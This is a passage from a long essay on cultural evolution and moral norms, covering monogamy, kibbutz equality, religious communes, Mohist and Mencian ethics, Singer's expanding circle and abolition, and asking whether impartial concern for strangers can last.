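Practices can spread much faster when groups copy each other than when groups without them fail. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs of lobster fishermen. A gang can see the antennas on its neighbours' boats and buy radios too, but it can't see their bookkeeping. A good method of bookkeeping may therefore spread only as gangs that lack it fail. Visible practices such as fasting or a style of marriage should spread by imitation more easily than an inner attitude.

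Some cases of selection between groups are hard to dispute. The marriage customs of the Nuer of southern Sudan held together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, so the Nuer could put more men into a fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they expanded quickly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many Dinka lineages.

Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as uncritically as many of the models assume. People also design and reshape institutions to suit themselves, and because people depend on their group's success, this often benefits the group.

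The direction of this selection matters more than its speed for an ethics of equal concern. Competition between tribes can reward members who sacrifice a great deal for one another, even though this may go strongly against inclination. But as Hardin argued, it offers much less support for giving to the rival tribe.

### Imposed monogamy

Monogamy may be the most successful norm that requires powerful people to act against inclination. In *The Puzzle of Monogamous Marriage* (2012), Henrich, Boyd and Richerson note that about 85 percent of the societies in the anthropological record have allowed men more than one wife. Yet monogamous marriage has become the law in most of the world, even though the rich and powerful men who might want several wives usually have the most influence over legislation.

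Their explanation starts with the men who would otherwise stay single. In a hypothetical community of 20 men and 20 women, the 12 highest-status men each marry one woman. Five of the 12 then take a second wife, two of those five take a third, and one of those two takes a fourth. All the women are now married, seven of the 12 husbands have only one wife, and eight men (40 percent) have none.

Henrich and colleagues argue that unmarried men take more risks and commit more crime, so a society that bans polygyny, and therefore has fewer unmarried men, should be safer. In a long study of men who had been in Massachusetts reform schools as boys, the men committed about 35 percent less crime while they were married. In China, where more boys than girls are born and many men remain single as a result, a rise of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women was associated with about 3 percent more violent and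 property crime. Men who can't look for another wife may also invest more in their children and save more. Societies with the rule would then prosper, and others would copy them. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in the early 1950s, India for Hindus in 1955, and Nepal in 1963.

Critics have questioned both the origin of the rule and its benefits. Laura Fortunato and Marco Archetti argued in *Evolution of Monogamous Marriage by Maximization of Inclusive Fitness* (2010) that monogamy may serve a man's reproductive interests where property loses value when heirs divide it. A landowner might have more surviving descendants if he left one good farm to one wife's children. If so, monogamy may at first have conflicted less with inclination than it seems to.

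*No Evidence That Polygynous Marriage Is a Harmful Cultural Practice in Northern Tanzania* (2015), by David Lawson and colleagues, compares households within 56 villages. Polygyny was more common in villages where people had less food and children were in worse health, but polygynous families did no worse than their monogamous neighbours and sometimes did better. Researchers who compare whole societies can therefore mistake the effects of poverty or drought for those of marriage customs.

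The claim about single men is also weaker than the example suggests. *High Rates of Polygyny Do Not Lock Large Proportions of Men Out of the Marriage Market* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) analysed census records of some 84 million people in 30 countries and found that men in places with more polygyny were generally not more likely to be unmarried. Husbands in these places tend to be older than their wives, and each generation tends to be larger than the last. If a population grows by 3 percent a year and men marry women eight years younger, there are about 27 percent more women of marrying age than men, before allowing for deaths. Many men can then have a second wife while nearly all the others have one.

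Law and religion can sustain monogamy for centuries, but we don't know how much of its spread came from making societies safer, because governments that banned polygyny were often copying powerful Western countries in many other ways at the same time. The norm is also narrower than it looks. Roman law allowed a man only one wife but let him have sex with the people he enslaved, and modern law lets a man marry several women one after another. Most men also give up nothing under monogamy, since few could have afforded a second wife, so it has many supporters that a rule of equal concern for strangers doesn't have.

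### The role of power

Models of conformity and prestige treat learning as voluntary. Fracchia and Lewontin, and the anthropologist William Durham, objected that this leaves out power, and Cofnas develops their objection. A ruler who can impose a practice by force doesn't need people to find it attractive. Authority differs from force in that followers accept a leader's right to tell them what to do. Copying a prestigious person may explain how someone becomes a Catholic, but the Pope can then change what many Catholics believe without persuading each of them.

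Cofnas thinks standard models of punishment don't capture this either. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, players could choose whether to join a group with punishment, anyone could punish anyone, and nobody could plan together. A hunter-gatherer often has nowhere else to go, and may regard expulsion as a death sentence. Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately imposed rules for the common good. The evidence comes largely from recent foragers, so it is uncertain how well Boehm's account describes people who lived a hundred thousand years ago.

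If a coalition can impose rules, biology may constrain those rules less than Wilson's leash suggests. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, tests this on a favourite example of a norm with biological roots, the taboo on incest. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck argued that people evolved to feel sexual aversion towards those they grew up with, and that the taboo expresses this feeling. Cofnas objects that the taboo is about siblings rather than childhood companions, and that it governs what everyone may do, whereas the aversion concerns only a person's own desires. People don't usually want to forbid others to do something, such as eating olives, just because they dislike doing it themselves.

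Cofnas thinks that evolved desires influence norms indirectly, because people enforce rules that serve their interests, and those interests depend partly on what they want by nature. He accepts that a norm tends to be less stable if it thwarts impulses that evolution gave to many people, since those people may resist it. The United States began enforcing a ban on alcohol in 1920 and repealed it in 1933, even though the ban was part of the Constitution and backed by courts and police.

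### Manners that survived

Resistance to a norm is easy to see when people repeal a law, but a slow drift towards rules that fit people's emotions is harder to measure. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found a way to measure this drift in *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), using a handbook of manners for boys that Erasmus published in 1530.

Nichols hypothesized that a norm is more likely to survive if it forbids something people already find upsetting. The test used a handbook of manners for boys. Its rules include turning away to spit, so that the saliva doesn't land on anyone, and laying a napkin over the left shoulder or forearm. Nichols had people judge which of the forbidden acts were disgusting and which of the rules are still part of good manners. Rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived.

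Unlike most explanations of why a norm lasted, the test includes rules that died out. But it covers only one book and one European tradition. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that Europeans became more easily disgusted over these centuries, partly because of books like this one. If judges today find an act disgusting because they grew up with a rule against it, the disgust may result from the rule's survival rather than explain it. This is less likely for bodily fluids, which disgust people in many cultures. Rules against spreading saliva may also have lasted because they prevent disease.

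Nichols extends his account to rules against harm, which draw support from the distress people feel when they see others suffer. This distress would help sustain an ethics of equal concern when strangers' suffering is visible, but would do little to sustain a rule about people the giver never sees.

### The kibbutz

The kibbutz is a better test of a whole way of life. Kibbutzim are communities in Israel whose founders, mostly secular socialists, wanted to abolish private property and weaken the economic role of the family. The first began in 1910, and by the late 1980s roughly 125,000 people lived in some 270 of them. Because members could leave, kibbutzim enforced their norms through gossip, shared work and votes, without police.

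Two kibbutz norms went strongly against inclination. The first was equal pay. Everyone's earnings went to the community, which provided housing, meals and schooling and gave each member a similar allowance, so a manager had no more to spend than someone who worked in the laundry. The second was communal child-rearing, which most kibbutzim practiced. From infancy, children lived with others their age in a children's house, where trained caregivers looked after them. They spent a few hours with their parents in the afternoon, then went back to sleep. The arrangement was meant to free women from housework and make children loyal to the community.

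Sleeping in children's houses was the first of these practices to end. A few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. Most of the others switched in the 1970s and 1980s, more followed around the 1991 Gulf War, and the practice had ended by the close of the 1990s. Equal pay lasted longer. Kibbutzim began paying members according to the market value of their work in the late 1990s, and about three-quarters had done so by the early 2010s, though many of them kept a safety net for poorer members.

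#### Why the children went home

Parental feeling is the obvious explanation for the end of the children's houses. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher reported that mothers had led the demand to have their children at home, often against the wishes of men who defended the founders' principles. The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied a kibbutz in the 1950s and expected its upbringing to change what men and women wanted. After returning, he concluded in *Gender and Culture* (1979) that it had changed those desires less than he expected, even in women who had grown up in children's houses.

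Some evidence suggests that the nights apart affected children. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi et al., 1994) compared infants who spent their days in similar group care but slept either at home or in a communal children's house. Of those who slept at home, 80 percent were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 percent of those who slept in the children's house. The samples were small, with about two dozen infants in each group.

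But kibbutzim also had economic reasons to change. Early settlements were poor, and one solid building for all the children was cheaper and easier to guard than a larger home for every family. As the communities grew richer, they could afford the extra rooms. Women also had reason to be dissatisfied, because the kibbutzim had promised them equality and then assigned most of them to kitchens, laundries and nurseries. A dissatisfied woman might prefer to look after her own child for reasons that have little to do with instinct.

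I think parental feeling was probably an important cause of the move to having children sleep at home, because the change reached even the most ideological kibbutzim and came decades before most kibbutzim gave up equal pay. Wealth helps explain why parents got their way when they did. Inclination had limited influence, though, since parents still accepted communal day care, which kept their children away for most of the day.

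#### Why equal pay ended

Inclination alone can't explain why kibbutzim abandoned equal pay, because people presumably liked money as much in 1950 as in 2000. The economist Ran Abramitzky emphasises what members could earn elsewhere. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), he found that more skilled members were more likely to leave and that wealthier kibbutzim stayed more equal.

A kibbutz's shared wealth gave members a reason to stay because they couldn't take a share of it with them if they left. Suppose an engineer could earn 150 a year in a city, while an equal share of the kibbutz's income is 100. If the engineer also gets housing and other common property worth 60 a year, staying is worth 160, more than the city offers. If the kibbutz loses most of its wealth and the property is worth only 10, staying is worth 110, and the engineer has a good reason to leave.

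Something like this happened after 1985, when the government brought very high inflation under control and many kibbutzim could not repay their loans. In the following decade, high-technology firms made leaving more rewarding. By then, many members had been born on a kibbutz and, unlike the founders, had never chosen its ideals.

This explanation fits the timing well, but inclination still matters, because outside wages tempt only people who want more than an equal share. Equal pay lasted for most of a century because the founders' conviction and the community's property outweighed that wish, and a minority of kibbutzim have kept it.

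### Communes with costly demands

Most other communes did less well. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined 83 communes from the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular. It counted the burdensome demands each made on its members, such as giving up alcohol, meat, jewellery or sex, wearing special clothes, or handing over their property.

Religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members as secular ones, and they lasted longer. Religious communes that made more demands also tended to survive longer than those that made fewer, but the number of demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

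The study is based on the idea of costly signalling. People who hope to live off others' work can easily claim to be loyal, but they are unlikely to give up meat and sex to belong to a community. Such demands therefore keep out free-riders and give the remaining members a reason to trust each other. On this view, a norm against inclination can help a community last because it is hard to follow.

That doesn't explain why the demands failed to help secular communes. Sosis and Bressler suggest that religious belief changes how people see the demands. A member who gives up coffee to save money can ask whether it is worth it and may find that it isn't, but one who gives it up because God commands it can't easily check the benefits. Regular rituals also renew the religious member's commitment.

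The study has an important weakness. A commune that lasts for a century has more time to add rules and leaves historians more documents from which to count them, which may explain part of the correlation. But evidence from living people also supports the study's finding. Sosis and Bradley Ruffle had members of religious and secular kibbutzim play a game in which two anonymous members of the same kibbutz drew on a shared sum of money. Religious men, especially those who prayed together daily, took less of it (*Religious Ritual and Cooperation*, 2003).

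### What upkeep costs

The more often people break a norm, the more enforcement it needs. In the village of 50, when one person breaks the fast each year, the 49 neighbours lose a total of 24.5 units by punishing the offender, who loses 49. That averages about 1.5 units per villager. If the fast were so unpleasant that ten people broke it each year, villagers would lose an average of nearly 15 units each to enforcement, which is more than they lose by fasting.

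A norm is easier to sustain if people learn to follow it without a threat, and some norms do become second nature in this way. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, 2007) found that diplomats from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets, while those from Kuwait averaged nearly 250 each per year. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by about 98 percent. The threat of a penalty made diplomats obey a rule that some of their colleagues had already followed without one.

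Habits of this kind can outlast the conditions that produced them. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn 2022) uses a simple model to explain why tradition persists. Some people work out for themselves what suits their circumstances, and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation. If circumstances change and 80 percent of people are copiers, a third of the population will still follow the old practice after five generations. If only 20 percent are copiers, the practice will be almost gone after two. A norm that police or priests no longer uphold could therefore survive for a century in a traditional society, but fewer people would follow it each generation unless something else supported it.

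Disgust seems to have supported some of Erasmus's rules. Communal sleeping in the kibbutz had little such support, and parents who had grown up with the practice still ended it. Monogamy probably falls in between, since most people in monogamous countries would feel jealous of a second spouse, but the law still has to deal with bigamists.

Another reason equal concern for strangers is difficult to enforce is that neighbours can see whether someone fasts or has two wives, but can't easily see whether someone cares about a child in another country. They can see what people give, however, and a government can collect money for foreign aid through taxes, so that people contribute whether or not they feel anything for the recipients. This requires auditors and a parliament willing to renew the tax, but taxpayers don't each have to overcome a preference for their own family every time they are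 paid.

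## Can reasoning carry ethics beyond what evolution favoured?

Institutions can maintain a norm, but someone has to propose it first and persuade other people that it is right. Chinese philosophers were already debating in the fourth century BCE whether argument could persuade people to accept a norm of equal concern for everyone, when most people love their own families more.

### Mozi and Mencius

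Mozi taught in the late fifth century BCE, when rival Chinese states were often at war. His best-known doctrine is *jian ai*, translated as "inclusive care", "impartial concern" or "universal love". The Chinese Text Project's *Book 4*, a set of essays compiled by his followers, traces crime and war to a single cause. A thief loves his own household but not other people's, so he robs theirs to enrich his own, and a lord invades his neighbours because he loves only his own state. If people regarded others' households and states as their own, nobody would steal or invade.

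Critics called Mozi's inclusive care a fine but impractical ideal. Mozi replied that rulers had persuaded people to do much harder things. Lord Ling of Chu liked slender waists, so his courtiers ate one meal a day until they had to lean on a wall to stand up. Mozi argued that inclusive care should be easier because people tend to return love and help. But the courtiers probably still enjoyed food, so his examples show that incentives can change what people do, not that they can make people care about strangers.

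He also asked his critics to imagine a man leaving for a war from which he may not return, who has to entrust his parents, wife and children to a friend. He argued that the man would surely choose a friend who treats other people's families as his own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* points out that the man has other options, such as a friend who puts his own family first but is still kind to others. The example also gives the man a reason to want other people to be impartial, but not to be impartial himself. It may still help explain how an impartial ethic spreads, since people who don't live by it can have a reason to teach it.

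Mencius, a follower of Confucius, defended graded love, in which people owe more to those closest to them. The Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong I* records his exchange with a Mohist named Yi Zhi, who held that we should love everyone equally but begin with our parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves his brother's child no more than a neighbour's baby. He had also noticed that Yi Zhi gave his own parents a lavish funeral, although Mohists favoured plain ones. According to the book, which Mencius's disciples compiled, Yi Zhi thought for a while and conceded.

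Scholars disagree about what Mencius meant to prove when he complained that Heaven gives living things one root and that Yi Zhi gave them two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* takes him to mean that impartial care departs from the nature Heaven gave us, and is therefore both perverse and impractical. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* disputes that he argued from human nature at all, and reads him as accusing the Mohists of combining particular attachments with universal ones. If that is right, his objection to impartial ethics concerns its consistency rather than whether people can live by it.

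Mencius thought that compassion reaches beyond the family. He said that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the parents were. He also thought people could extend such feelings, and tried to persuade a king to do so. The king had spared a frightened ox on its way to slaughter but ignored his subjects' suffering from taxes and war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mencius believed that most people can extend their compassion only if they have enough to eat, live without fear of violence, and receive moral teaching.

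The two schools were closer in practice than in theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* observes that the Mohists' examples of inclusive care are modest: not harming others, helping neighbours in need, and looking after orphans and old people who have no family. Only rulers had to work equally for everyone. Later Mohists said outright that we should care equally about all people but do more for those close to us.

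### Why Mohism disappeared

The Mohists were as influential as any Chinese school in the fourth and third centuries BCE, but they had disappeared by about 100 BCE. The school had problems other than its impartial ethics, so its disappearance is not clear evidence that such ethics cannot last.

Mohists were experts in defending besieged cities, and they hurried to help small states that larger ones attacked. After the state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BCE, no small states were left to defend. The emperor began to favour Confucianism in 136 BCE. By then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, other schools had adopted the most attractive Mohist ideas. A Confucian official, Gongsun Hong, even defined benevolence as "inclusively caring without partiality". The ideas that remained distinctively Mohist were mostly austere, such as opposition to music and elaborate ritual, and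 offered little to the rich and powerful. The complaint in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* that Mohism goes against people's hearts is about this severe way of life, not inclusive care.

Small families are unlikely to have caused the Mohists' decline. The Mohists considered a large population one of the main benefits of good government, and their numbers fell too fast for low birth rates to explain. Suppose they had 30 percent fewer children than other people and recruited nobody. In the simplest model of family size, a person's odds of belonging to the school would still be about a sixth of their original level after five generations, or roughly 125 to 150 years. Such a widespread movement would have had plenty of members left.

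The end of Mohism gives some support to the view that people abandon an ethics that fits their feelings badly, since its austerity probably drove people away. But other schools wanted to keep its inclusive care. In the eleventh century, the Confucian Zhang Zai wrote that all people were his brothers and sisters, and a younger scholar worried that this sounded too much like Mozi. Buddhism, which reached China around the first century CE, taught compassion for all sentient beings and outlasted many dynasties. Inclusive care survived in a less demanding form, at least among Confucians, who continued to teach that people owe more to their parents than to strangers.

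### Huxley's garden

The theory of natural selection gave this old dispute a new form. T. H. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's leading public defender, argued in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that morality opposes the struggle for existence. He called nature's way of working the "cosmic process" and said that laws and moral rules serve to curb it. In his view, they require self-restraint instead of self-assertion and are meant to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

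Huxley rejected the idea that we can learn what is right by looking at what evolution favours, but he did not promise that ethics would prevail. In an essay published the following year, he compared society to a garden, where delicate plants grow only as long as the gardener keeps weeding. Leslie Stephen replied within months of the lecture in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*. He feared that human society might lose a fight against the whole of nature.

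Comparing morality to a garden usefully illustrates how a norm can need constant upkeep, but it makes morality look more foreign to human nature than it is. Natural selection also produced parental love and loyalty between friends. Mencius was building on an existing feeling when he asked the king to extend to his subjects the compassion he had felt for an ox.

### A biological capacity and cultural codes

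In *Biology Precedes, Culture Transcends* (1998), the geneticist Francisco Ayala distinguishes the capacity to judge actions as right or wrong from the codes people use to judge them. The capacity requires people to foresee the results of their actions, prefer some results to others, and choose between courses of action. Ayala thinks these abilities came with high intelligence, which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors make tools. Someone shaping a stone into a knife, for example, has to imagine using it to cut. If so, moral judgment is a by-product of intelligence, and selection never favoured it for its own sake.

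He argues that the codes are products of culture, like languages. Humans are born able to learn a language, but their biology doesn't determine whether it is Spanish or Japanese.

The analogy with language works less well for norms that affect family size, because a vow of celibacy reduces how many descendants a person has, while speaking Spanish instead of Japanese does not. Ayala concedes that people accept norms more readily if they fit biological tendencies, and that groups whose norms depart too far from what survival requires will die out. His view is close to Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash. It also overlooks recruitment, since celibate orders have lasted for many centuries by recruiting people born outside them.

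Even if our capacity for moral judgment is a by-product rather than an adaptation, evolved emotions may have shaped the content of moral codes ever since people began to have them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of morality and evolution.

### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer wrote *The Expanding Circle* (1981) largely in reply to Wilson. He accepted that concern for others began with kin, partners and the group, but he thought humans had also evolved the ability to reason. He compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it may end up further along than they meant to go. His example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who is said to have opened Euclid at Pythagoras' theorem, declared it impossible, and then followed the proof back through the earlier propositions it depended on until he was convinced.

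Singer thought that moral argument could work in the same way. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who says "I should get the best meat because I want it" will persuade no one, so he offers a reason that others could accept, such as "whoever makes the kill gets the best meat". Because that rule would apply equally if someone else had made the kill, the hunter has begun to treat his own interests as no more important, in themselves, than those of others in the group. He can then easily ask why his group's interests should count for more than those of other groups. "They are not our people" is no better a reason than "he is not me", because the other group could say the same. The reasoning ends with equal consideration for the interests of every being that has interests, including animals.

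People could reach that conclusion without natural selection favouring it directly, because selection favoured the ability to reason, which helps people find food, plan and settle disputes. Selection could not easily remove the conclusions that don't help people survive or reproduce while keeping the ones that do.

Singer's argument has a gap. Someone can accept that reasons must apply to everybody and still hold that all parents should put their own children first, which is roughly what Mencius taught. Consistency rules out the claim that my child matters more than yours from everyone's point of view, but it doesn't rule out my caring more about mine. Singer needs a further premise to reach equal concern, such as that partiality is justified only if it makes things go better overall. Many people reject that premise after careful thought.

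Reasoning sometimes leads people far from what selection would favour. Anyone who learns that evolution has disposed them to favour their own group can decide that the favouritism is unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions people who believe that we should impoverish ourselves and limit our own reproduction to help distant strangers, or even that everyone should stop having children. It is hard to see how evolved feelings could have biased anyone towards these views. Such people are rare, though, and we can't infer from their existence how far their views could spread.

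### From seeing an argument to acting on it

Even if Singer's reasoning were flawless, people might understand it without changing their behaviour. Mencius had the same problem with his king, who could see that his subjects resembled the ox but didn't want to lower their taxes. The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming later argued that people who know what is right but don't do it don't really know it yet. This makes knowledge sufficient for action by definition, but doesn't explain how to produce that kind of knowledge.

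Discomfort with inconsistency may motivate people to follow moral reasoning. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) described white Americans who believed in equality but practised discrimination, and predicted that this conflict would push them towards equality. But people can also relieve the discomfort by giving up the principle or thinking about something else.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that reasons rarely cause moral judgments. Someone has a gut feeling that abortion is wrong, for example, and then comes to believe that life begins at conception. If most judgments are like this, arguments for equal concern will mainly persuade people who already lean towards it. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a moral view, and names philosophers as likely examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an intuition may itself be the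 result of earlier reasoning, and that the reasoning of philosophers and religious leaders can influence the moral feelings of a whole society. Most people would then learn the conclusion as children and never need to follow the argument.

Philosophers are not especially good evidence that reasoning changes behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Sixty percent of those who specialised in ethics thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the non-philosophers. The two groups differed by 41 percentage points in opinion but by only 8 in what they ate.

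An experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer himself, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), had a more encouraging result. They assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had discussed charity. Campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

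So an argument can change what some people do, at least for a while and when the sacrifice is small, since choosing a different lunch is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income. But an ethical system can persist without persuading many people. If its followers have families of ordinary size, a trickle of recruits can sustain it as a small minority, as the model of retention and recruitment showed. A class that permanently convinced one student in a hundred would be enough, though nobody knows whether the effect on these students lasted.

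Selection might also make people less likely to act on moral arguments, even though Singer is right that it can't easily remove a general ability to reason. Many people reason very well about engineering or law but are unmoved by arguments about distant strangers. If people who act on such arguments have fewer children than people who don't, and the difference in how they respond is partly heritable, those who don't will become more common. There is no direct evidence that this is happening, and at the rates measured for other traits it would take many centuries to have much effect.

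### Railton's comparison with science

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks evolved creatures can achieve impartial morality, but can never be sure of keeping it. In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?*, a 2010 newspaper column, he grants that natural selection would not favour someone who gave everyone's interests equal weight. He expects selection to produce people who are "us-ish", meaning loyal to their own side rather than purely selfish or impartial. Such people can be more dangerous than selfish ones because they can gang up on outsiders.

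But selection wouldn't favour disinterested curiosity either. Someone who looked for urgent, useful information would have done better than someone who followed logic wherever it led. People still built modern science by developing experiments and standards of evidence that correct for individual bias. Railton thinks law and morality have changed in a similar way over centuries. Empathy may come more easily towards relatives, but it also helps us understand what an enemy thinks and feels. The ability to learn rules may have evolved because it helped children speak their parents' language and find their place in a hierarchy, but people now use it to learn egalitarian rules.

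A reader of the column objected that this gives only necessary conditions for impartial morality, when we also want to know what made it develop. The comparison with science has another weakness. If an engineer miscalculates, the bridge may fall, but a country that ignores the interests of foreigners may do very well. Science can also depend on a small number of people, because a vaccine protects patients who know nothing about immunology. Equal concern does little for strangers unless many people act on it or a few get it written into law.

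### Flexible moral psychology

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain what makes inclusive morality develop. They argue mainly against what they call "evoconservatism", the view that humans evolved a tribal morality, so reforms that require widespread concern for outsiders are unlikely to take hold or last. "Evoliberals" accept this account but still want the reforms, and propose changing human nature with biotechnology.

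Buchanan and Powell reject the diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think humans evolved to respond differently to different surroundings, which biologists call adaptive plasticity. Water fleas, for example, grow protective spines when chemicals in the water indicate nearby predators. On their theory, people become more tribal when there are signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, competition or threats to the group's cohesion, and more inclusive when such signs are rare. Both responses could have helped early humans, since strangers might bring an infection or an attack, but could also be trading partners, allies or mates.

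This resembles Mencius's view that compassion grows when people are fed and safe but, unlike his view, gives perceptions a large role. A politician who convinces voters that immigrants carry disease could make those voters more tribal even if the claim is false.

The theory is also untestable if we judge how threatened people felt by how tribal they became, so researchers have to measure perceived threat separately. In addition, "inclusive" is a weaker standard than equal concern. A person can believe that nobody should be a slave and that foreigners have rights while spending nearly everything on her own children. Buchanan and Powell's examples of progress may therefore show that people can stop treating outsiders as worthless, but not that they can value outsiders as much as their own families.

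### Abolition

One of Buchanan and Powell's main examples is the end of the Atlantic slave trade, a cause Thomas Clarkson took up after being moved by his own argument. In 1785, he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted to win the prize, and did. On the way to London afterwards, he got off his horse and sat by the road, thinking that if the essay was true, somebody should end the trade. He spent much of his life trying to do so. By his estimate, some 300,000 people in Britain gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s.

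In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for sixty years, and that the country lost about 5,000 lives in the effort. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) found that the slave colonies were still growing in value when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, which is evidence against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain turned against slavery when it stopped being profitable.

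This is strong evidence against the claim that evolved tribalism makes such reforms impossible, but weaker evidence that impartial reasoning is powerful. Kaufmann and Pape concluded that many abolitionists cared less about a worldwide moral community than about ridding their own society of sin, and that they succeeded partly because they held the balance of power in Parliament. Enslaved people also compelled action through revolts, above all in Haiti.

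The timing only partly fits the theory that threat narrows moral concern. The campaign began in peacetime and lost support in the 1790s, when revolution in France and Haiti frightened the British upper classes. But Parliament abolished the slave trade during a long war against Napoleon. Abolitionists had prepared the way a year earlier with a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a way to hurt the enemy. Skilful politicians can apparently use a threat to widen moral concern as well as to narrow it.

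Slavery itself stayed legal for longer, until 1834 in most British colonies, 1865 in the United States and 1888 in Brazil. None of these places has brought it back in the five to seven generations since. However, hardly anyone today is tempted to own slaves, and opposing slavery doesn't lead people to have fewer children. The success of abolition is therefore weak evidence about whether a norm that does lead people to have fewer children can last.

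### Human rights

Railton, and Buchanan and Powell, also point to human rights. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against and eight abstaining. The deadliest war in history had ended three years earlier, and much of Europe and Asia was poor and afraid of another war. This case does not fit a simple rule that inclusive norms arise only after long periods of safety. Defenders of the rule could reply that the governments with most influence over the text had just won the war, but they would then have to specify whose safety matters.

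The Declaration had no means of enforcement, and Britain and France voted for it while ruling large colonial empires. The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s. If he is right, the movement is about two generations old, which is too little time to show that it can survive a long decline.

### If prosperity and security decline

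Buchanan and Powell accept that inclusive morality is fragile, and their critics can argue that the conditions that favour it are unusual, since wealthy, peaceful societies are a small part of human history. If such societies also have too few children to replace themselves, they may become poorer or lose ground to more insular groups, as Hanson predicts. The table shows what the main views imply about such a decline, although not all of their defenders have made forecasts in this form.

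| View | During the decline | If safety returns |
|---|---|---|
| Evoconservatism | Concern shrinks to family and nation almost everywhere | Wider concern may revive, but stays shallow |
| Buchanan and Powell | Concern shrinks wherever people feel threatened, rightly or not | Wider concern revives if institutions do |
| Singer | Practice becomes less generous, but some people keep the ideal because the argument for it is unchanged | The ideal spreads again from them and from books |
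| Selection through family size | The effect depends on who has children, not on fear | Recovery is harder if receptive people have left few descendants |

Most of these views predict that people under threat care less about outsiders, and there is some evidence for this. In *Terrorist Events and Attitudes toward Immigrants* (2013), Joscha Legewie compared people interviewed for a large European survey before and after the Bali bombing of October 2002, which happened while the survey was under way. Views of immigrants became more negative after the attack in some countries and regions but not in others.

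War can make people more generous, but mainly towards those around them. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Michal Bauer and colleagues, reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to be more involved in their communities and to cooperate more with others locally. Some evidence suggests this was especially true towards members of their own group.

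More recent evidence doesn't show a simple link between safety and inclusiveness. In a survey Cappelen and colleagues published in 2025, people in Ethiopia gave strangers the largest share of the money, although their country is poor and had a civil war between 2020 and 2022. Respondents in Israel, which is far richer but often under attack, gave among the smallest shares, as did those in China, which is at peace. Most of the strangers in the survey were compatriots, so it is weak evidence about concern for foreigners.

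Government decisions in 2025 are equally hard to explain with one theory. In February, Britain announced it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income to pay for defence, citing the threat from Russia. Buchanan and Powell would expect this. But the United States closed its main aid agency in the same year, when it was richer than ever and in no danger of invasion. Their theory can explain this only if Americans felt threatened anyway, or if the decision reflected the views of a few leaders more than those of the public.

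The same threat can lead people to accept one group of strangers and turn away another. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European Union countries gave temporary protection to more than four million Ukrainians, while many of those countries tightened their rules for refugees from elsewhere. Sharing an enemy probably made Ukrainians seem less like outsiders, but it did not help people fleeing other wars.

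## Would dying out count against an ethical system?

If equal concern for strangers disappeared over the next five hundred years because its followers had small families and won few recruits, that alone wouldn't show that people were right to give it up. Aristarchus of Samos correctly argued in the third century BCE that the Earth goes round the Sun, but almost nobody agreed for nearly 1,800 years.

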